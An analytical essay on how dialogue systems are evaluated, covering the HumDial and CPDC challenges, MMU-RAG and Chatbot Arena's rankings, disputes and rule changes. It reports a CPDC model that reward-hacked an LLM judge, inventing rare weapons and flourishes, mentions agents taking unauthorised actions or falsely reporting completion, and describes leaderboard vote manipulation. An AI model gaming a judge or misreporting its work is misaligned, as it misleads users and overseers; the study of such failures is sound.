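The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge tested spoken dialogue systems. In the emotional intelligence track, systems had to follow a speaker's changing emotions (Task 1), explain what caused them (Task 2) and reply with empathy (Task 3). Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge*, give the formula:

score = 0.2 × Task 1 + 0.2 × Task 2 + 0.1 × empathy of the text + 0.25 × emotional appropriateness + 0.25 × naturalness

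The model Qwen3-Omni-30B produced the first three scores. Twenty people, ten for Chinese and ten for English, rated the spoken replies for emotional appropriateness and naturalness. All scores were out of 5.

| Team | Task 1 (model) | Task 2 (model) | Text empathy (model) | Appropriateness (people) | Naturalness (people) | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleAI | 4.97 | 4.98 | 3.85 | 3.79 | 3.78 | 4.27 |
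| NJU-TencentHY | 4.90 | 5.00 | 4.14 | 3.71 | 3.68 | 4.24 |
| BJTU_Unisound_team | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4.02 | 3.85 | 3.77 | 4.21 |
| SenseDialog | 3.67 | 4.92 | 4.93 | 3.75 | 3.66 | 4.06 |

The formula gives human and model scores equal weight, but the model had more influence on the ranking because its scores varied more. Among these four teams, the model's weighted contribution varied by 0.18 points and the human contribution by less than 0.06. BJTU_Unisound_team had the highest average human rating but finished third. Its lead over TeleAI on the human ratings was only 0.025 points, which chance could easily explain.

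Across the seven teams and the baseline, the model's ranking for text empathy had a correlation of 0.79 with the average human ranking, but among the top four the correlation was −0.6. The simulator at DSTC8 had likewise separated strong systems from weak ones without ordering the strong ones. The comparison is imperfect because the model assessed the words and people assessed the spoken reply, so SenseDialog may have written excellent replies but delivered them less well.

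Zhao and colleagues do not say whether teams knew which model would judge them, or whether any team trained on its scores. The near-perfect marks for the first two tasks would be hard to interpret in either case because they leave almost no room to distinguish the best systems.

### CPDC 2025: training on a judge

CPDC teams built characters for computer games, such as a guild clerk who tells players about quests. Task 1 required the character to call the right functions in the game, Task 2 tested conversation, and Task 3 combined the two. One track allowed only the commercial model GPT-4o-mini, while the other, the GPU track, let teams train open models.

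*Final Evaluation Process*, from the contest site AIcrowd, describes the automatic score for conversation as the average of an LLM judge's score and BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a reply with a reference. The organisers used two metrics to make the score harder to exploit, because they worried that either one alone would correlate less with human judgement as teams repeatedly optimised their systems for it.

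The eight teams with the best automatic scores went on to a round robin, in which people compared sample dialogues from each pair of teams. Three evaluators judged the quality of the replies, and two judged whether the character's statements fitted its persona and world. ConvAI2 had also used automatic scores to choose its finalists, but this contest used a better metric and admitted more teams to the final.

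Teams could read the judge's published design, but the organisers had changed its prompt for 2025. They also scored Task 3 on private data, according to *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025), another team's report. Partly for these reasons, and partly because it had few official submissions, the Microsoft-linked team MSRA_SC built its own judge with GPT-4o. In *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs*, Huang, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe the team's results from using LLM-judge scores for training.

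Their model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the judge scored them. Training then made replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depended on how many standard deviations the score was from the average, and this scaling can magnify a small bias. Suppose five replies are equally good but one contains a dramatic flourish, and the judge scores them 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The reply with the flourish gets an adjustment of +2, and the others get −0.5 each.

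According to the team's judge, the trained model beat the untrained one in 85.4% of comparisons, but the official conversation score did not improve. Better prompts and input handling had raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.55 to 0.61, and adding the training took it to 0.60. For function calls, where the reward came from an exact comparison with the right answer, the same training method raised the official score from 0.49 to 0.57. This contrast suggests that the problem was the judge's scores rather than the training method.

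In one example, a player asks what rewards the quests offer. In the reference reply, the guild pays in gold and offers no special items. The trained model's reply describes the character's twinkling eyes, then promises rare weapons and magic items. Huang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to raise the score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

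The human results complicate this account, because MSRA_SC came first for conversation in the human evaluation of Task 3's GPU track (AIcrowd, *Winners & Call for Paper*, 2025). The team describes training with both rewards for that task, but does not say exactly which version it entered. The livelier style may have done better with people than on the official metric, since a long reply is likely to lose marks when BLEURT compares it with a short reference.

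AIcrowd says the organisers confirmed a high correlation between their judge and human ratings, but the published results are too limited to check this. They give human ranks only for the top three teams in each track, and those teams' automatic scores were often almost equal. In the GPU track of Task 2, for instance, the winner scored 0.618 and the runner-up 0.619. One GPT-4o-mini entry, from TU_Character_lab, ranked first for the quality of its replies and seventh for consistency with its persona and world, a difference that a single automatic score would have hidden.

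### MMU-RAG: a team changes its method

The MMU-RAG competition at NeurIPS 2025 was for systems that search documents before answering a question. The task was closer to question answering than to extended conversation, but some queries came from real chatbot conversations (NeurIPS, 2025). The organisers combined word-overlap and similarity metrics, an LLM judge, human ratings and live votes between pairs of answers. MMU-RAG's *NeurIPS 2025 Competition* (2025) lists the judge's criteria, including factuality and citation quality, but does not name the model. The static and live evaluations had separate awards, so a team could choose which to aim for.

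One winning team changed how it developed its system because of the scoring. *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition* (Ran, Alaofi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had won LiveRAG earlier in 2025 with a system it developed using artificial questions and an LLM judge. For MMU-RAG, the team concentrated on the live votes, so it had 20 people try the system for two hours. Participants submitted an average of 17 queries each, marked answers as good or bad, and commented on them.

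The team compared two versions, one that searched once and one that searched repeatedly. Their overall approval was similar, but comments showed that the first was weak on complicated questions and the second too wordy on simple ones. The team then built a system that chose between them according to the question, and it won the live award for open-source systems. The participants were mostly researchers and students in related fields. Nobody tested whether an LLM judge would have led the team to the same design.

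NightFeats, the other live winner in the text track, shows how poorly the older metrics predicted the votes. *NightFeats @ MMU-RAGent NeurIPS 2025* (Fever and Aslam, 2026) reports a word-overlap score of 0.159, below the organisers' two commercial baselines at 0.181 and 0.200. Fever and Aslam attribute the low score to the citations in their answers, which the reference answers lacked. They also claim that the LLM judge scored NightFeats above the baselines, but their results table gives no judge scores for it. The two teams' reports therefore cannot show how closely the judge agreed with the voters.

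## Chatbot Arena: a live contest with no end date, 2023–2026

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better reply. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in April 2023 and used the votes to rank the models. Its operators later renamed it LMArena, then shortened the name to Arena in January 2026.

Developers treat Chatbot Arena like a shared task with ongoing human evaluation, although its founders did not set it up as one. They know how the ranking works, enter their models, study the results and return with new versions. The Arena has no deadline, training data, final or prize, and the test consists of whatever people type that day. The rewards are also larger than in a shared task. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that a high place can affect a company's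 publicity, funding and revenue.

### From one vote to a ranking

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the site collects a vote:

1. A visitor types a prompt. The site chooses two models and shows their replies side by side as Model A and Model B.
2. The visitor can continue the conversation with both.
3. The visitor votes that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad.
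4. The site then reveals the models' names.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked people to compare replies because so many different people would struggle to share one marking standard. On a star scale like the one Alexa users were given, a harsh rater may give a reply two stars and a generous rater may give it five, yet both may agree on which of two replies is better.

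By January 2024, 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes on the site, covering more than 50 models. Conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so at most 30% went beyond the first reply. Although the evaluation was interactive, it mostly compared single replies.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score ξ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

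A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes together. Two models need never meet, because the program can compare them through shared opponents. The site converts the scores to the range of Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A leads B by d points, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win 64% of the votes that pick a winner. If it leads by 10 points, it should win 51.4%. Suppose A and B have been compared only with each other, and A has won 640 of 1,000 votes. The fitted gap is 100 points, and one more win for A would widen it by about 0.27 points.

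The scores are therefore uncertain until a model has many votes. If its opponents are about as good and nobody votes for a tie, its score has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each score, which gives the best and worst ranks consistent with the uncertainty.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

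In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, but it had entered a different version on the leaderboard, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena promised to tighten its policies and added the downloadable version to the site.

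Press reports that month put the experimental version second and the downloadable one 32nd. People who compared them found that the experimental version wrote longer replies with many emojis, while the downloadable one was plainer. In an extreme example from Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, someone asked the experimental version what time it was and got bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but no simple answer.

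Meta tuned one model in two ways, and the version tuned for human preference did much better on a test of human preference. This is unusually good evidence that a scoring procedure changed what a developer built. It does not show that style alone accounted for the 30-place gap in rank, because Meta did not publish all the differences between the versions.

Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters chose a reply that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The company sells a rival kind of rating, so it has an interest in finding fault with amateur voters. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that the site's votes agreed well with those of experts.

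### Adjusting for style

The operators had introduced a correction for such habits, called style control, in August 2024. It adds measurable features of the two replies to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …))

Each z measures how much the two replies differ on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, list items or bold phrases. The regression estimates the weights β and the models' scores together from the votes. If voters tend to prefer longer replies whichever models wrote them, the weight for length accounts for that preference.

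Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points in the ordinary ranking and usually writes longer replies. One unit in the exponent equals 174 points, so if the extra length adds 0.2 to the exponent in a typical comparison, it accounts for about 35 points of the lead, and the adjusted lead is about 15.

When the operators first applied the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The correction moved the experimental Maverick only from second to fifth, according to LMArena's launch announcement. Most of that version's advantage over the downloadable one therefore came from things the correction did not measure.

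Style control can adjust only for features that someone has chosen to measure. Flattery, a confident tone and jokes may also win votes, and a developer who knows which features are measured can optimise for others. Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves, since a reply may be longer because it answers the whole question. It does not correct for false statements that voters miss.

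The size of such effects depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators went back to the ordinary formula for web-search models in August 2025 because style affected votes on those models differently.

Some other biases are easier to remove. In 2026 the operators began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. They found that voters in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the chat's earlier replies. They added a term for each bias to the formula. The site decides which reply goes on the left, so the effect of position is much easier to separate from quality than the effect of length, which is a property of the reply.

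### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of favouring a few large companies. They combined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

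Their best-known finding concerned private testing. Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and then decide which to release. To count these entries, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 on the leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

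These counts are approximate because a model's answers can misidentify its maker. The period also included Meta's launch, so other companies may have tested as heavily at other times.

Private testing also gives developers data, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the proportion of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also allowed the maker of an unreleased model to receive a sample of up to 20% of the votes. The equivalent in a conventional shared task would be giving some teams a much larger development set than others, drawn from the same source as the test.

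To estimate how much the Arena data helped, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each reply against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

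| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a far larger increase than chance could produce with 500 prompts. Singh and colleagues go further than the results allow when they take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. A model can become much better at answering open questions without learning more facts, and the improvement would not show up in its MMLU score. A better check would have used open questions from people who don't use the site.

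### How much could 27 variants gain?

The highest-scoring of several equally good entries will score too high by chance. For 27 entries, the expected excess is 2.0 standard errors. If each of Meta's variants had 3,000 votes, the top scorer would appear about 13 points better than it was, and with 1,000 votes each, about 22 points. A false lead of 13 points means winning only 51.9% of votes instead of 50%, but it could still raise a model several places where scores are close.

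Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains, but their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. The gain is about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. By the same best-of-k arithmetic, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. Both are well above the error expected after 3,000 votes, so most of the assumed spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

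If the variants differ in quality, the gain from picking the highest scorer is partly real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured score has a standard error of 6.3. The highest scorer of 27 will then appear about 42 points above the average. On fresh votes it would still be about 38 points above, because voters do prefer it to the average variant.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Chance could easily explain this difference of about 1.1 standard errors, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, which is more likely to reflect a real difference in how much voters liked them.

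Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can apply this arithmetic exactly, because the scores of the 27 variants remain private.

### The operators' reply and the rules since

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the researchers for their feedback but rejected most of their conclusions.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Data for open models | 8.9% for fully open-source models, 29.7% for models with open weights | 40.9% for all open models |
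| Gain from private testing | 50 to 100 points in simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes |
| Identical models, different scores | A second entry can help | The difference is within statistical error |
| Who could test privately | A few preferred companies, under an unstated policy | Anyone, capacity permitting, under a policy published in March 2024 |
| Training on Arena data | More than doubled the win rate | The test used an LLM judge and no human votes |
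| How often models appear | Up to 34% of a day's comparisons for Google's or OpenAI's models, 3.3% for Reka's | The best models appear more often to improve the user's experience |

The first dispute is mostly about how to label open models, since the researchers' two figures for them add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. LMArena's point about the LLM judge is also fair, because earlier tests had shown that a fixed, irrelevant reply could score 83 on ArenaHard's automatic version. A high score there does not by itself show what human voters would prefer.

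LMArena has the better estimate of the statistical error from private testing. The best-of-k formula gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. Ties between replies would lower that somewhat, so LMArena's figure of 11 is plausible. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, adds that this error shrinks as new votes arrive. It also argues that real differences between variants are not a problem, because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

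That argument depends on what "best" means. Selecting the variant that voters prefer is useful if their votes reflect what the model's users need. If people vote partly for emojis, selecting among 27 variants will favour emojis too, and new votes from the same public will confirm the choice.

Access also remains in dispute. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four for Cohere on the main leaderboard, all entered for their experiments. The published policy may have been open to everyone, with only a few companies realising how much they could do with it. The absence of academic entries fits both this explanation and LMArena's, that large companies test more models because they make more.

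The operators have since changed several rules. In September 2025 they began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived after release. They also publish a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list named only 47. Retirement matters because the mix of prompts changes over time, and a retired model's score rests on older prompts.

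Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Maverick problem. A developer that wants an early public score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or withhold the result.

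Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendations to publish every private score and set a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Developers may still test as many unreleased variants as the system can handle, receive the scores privately and withdraw any they choose. However, the policy guarantees that every comparison includes at least one public model and that at least 20% include only public models. Arena also shares conversations with the makers of unreleased models to help them improve, so the same visitors still provide both the test and material that developers can use to prepare for it.

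### A referee with paying customers

The university project became a company in April 2025, when its founders announced Arena Intelligence Inc. (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup*, 2025). They promised that the leaderboard would never favour any provider. In September they launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for businesses and AI developers. By June 2026 paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

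Arena thus sells services to some of the companies it ranks. This does not show that it favours them. It has published some of the votes and the program that calculates the ranking, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they cannot check the private tests or the data that Arena withholds.

The company has also moved beyond votes on chat, with separate leaderboards for web development, search, documents, images and video, and one for expert-level questions, which make up 5.5% of prompts. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks using signs of success or failure in the user's behaviour, such as downloading a file or expressing disapproval. The Alignment Index, launched that October, measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished.

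These measures depend less on whether a reply looks attractive, but they have also needed corrections. Arena's "steerability" score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and more mistakes gave it more chances. Arena changed the rule in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge. In October it corrected a similar fault in its score for recovering from command-line errors, and began using an LLM judge to decide what counted as an error.

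### Votes, prompts and extra models as weapons

An open website also lets people vote dishonestly. Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models:

- In strategic voting, the attacker votes for the favoured model whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. This raised some models by up to 15 places. A slower method that recalculated the scores before each vote raised some by up to 20.
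- In strategic prompting, the attacker asks only about subjects, or in languages, where the favoured model is strong.
- In strategic nomination, the attacker adds copies of a third model that helps the favoured one. Ten copies moved one model from 19th place to fourth.

The last method works because a model's score depends on all its opponents. Suppose models A and B are tied, with half the voters preferring each. Someone then adds model C, which every voter ranks below A but half rank above B. A now wins 75% of its comparisons on average and B wins 50%, so A takes the lead even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

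To vote strategically, an attacker must know which models wrote the anonymous replies. For open models, the researchers calculated the probability each candidate model assigned to a reply and picked the model with the highest. They were right more than 80% of the time. For commercial models, they compared the text with a sample reply and were right 40 to 50% of the time.

Moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, and the largest gains took up to 10,000, about a tenth of the data. The researchers added these votes to stored records, so they did not have to get past the live site's defences. Arena limits votes from each internet address, removes conversations that try to expose a model's identity, and since September 2025 has dropped voters with statistically unusual voting patterns. A patient attacker might avoid these checks, but the study doesn't show that any developer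 has tried.

### Whether fresh prompts prevent overfitting

New prompts make the test hard to memorise, though less so than one might expect, because many prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that about a fifth of the 197,217 single-turn prompts Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of December's prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% including close paraphrases.

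The benefit from this repetition is probably modest. If 9% of next month's prompts are familiar, and preparation raises a model's win rate on those from 50% to 70%, its overall win rate rises from 50% to 51.8%, a gain of about 12 points on Arena's rating scale. Since July 2025, Arena has also limited how often the most common prompts count, which removes around 10% of votes.

Developers have more to gain from learning what kinds of question people ask and what kinds of answer they like. They can then prepare for the usual mix of questions without seeing future ones in advance. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of prompts concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded much work with long documents.

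The Maverick case suggests that voters' tastes were the more important target. Its experimental version could use the same lively style on nearly every prompt, so it did not need to recognise any of them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how well a model's output persuades typical users, rather than how well the model performs in long, consequential tasks. This describes the risk well for questions whose answers voters cannot check, but it is too sweeping, since voters can often tell whether an explanation is clear or a program runs.

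Fresh prompts therefore prevent overfitting to a fixed set of questions, but developers can still overfit to voters' tastes. The change is still worthwhile, because a model tuned to public taste is more useful than one that has memorised 500 answers, and many of its users will share the voters' tastes. The ranking is least informative among the leading models, where real differences in ability are small and a slightly more appealing style can decide the order.

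The audience changes too. English fell from more than 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, so a model tuned for the early visitors would have been poorly suited to the later ones. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have also risen. In the Alexa Prize, rising expectations made it hard to compare star ratings between years. They affect votes between two replies less, because the same voter judges both, but a style that impressed visitors in 2025 may still lose votes once it becomes familiar.
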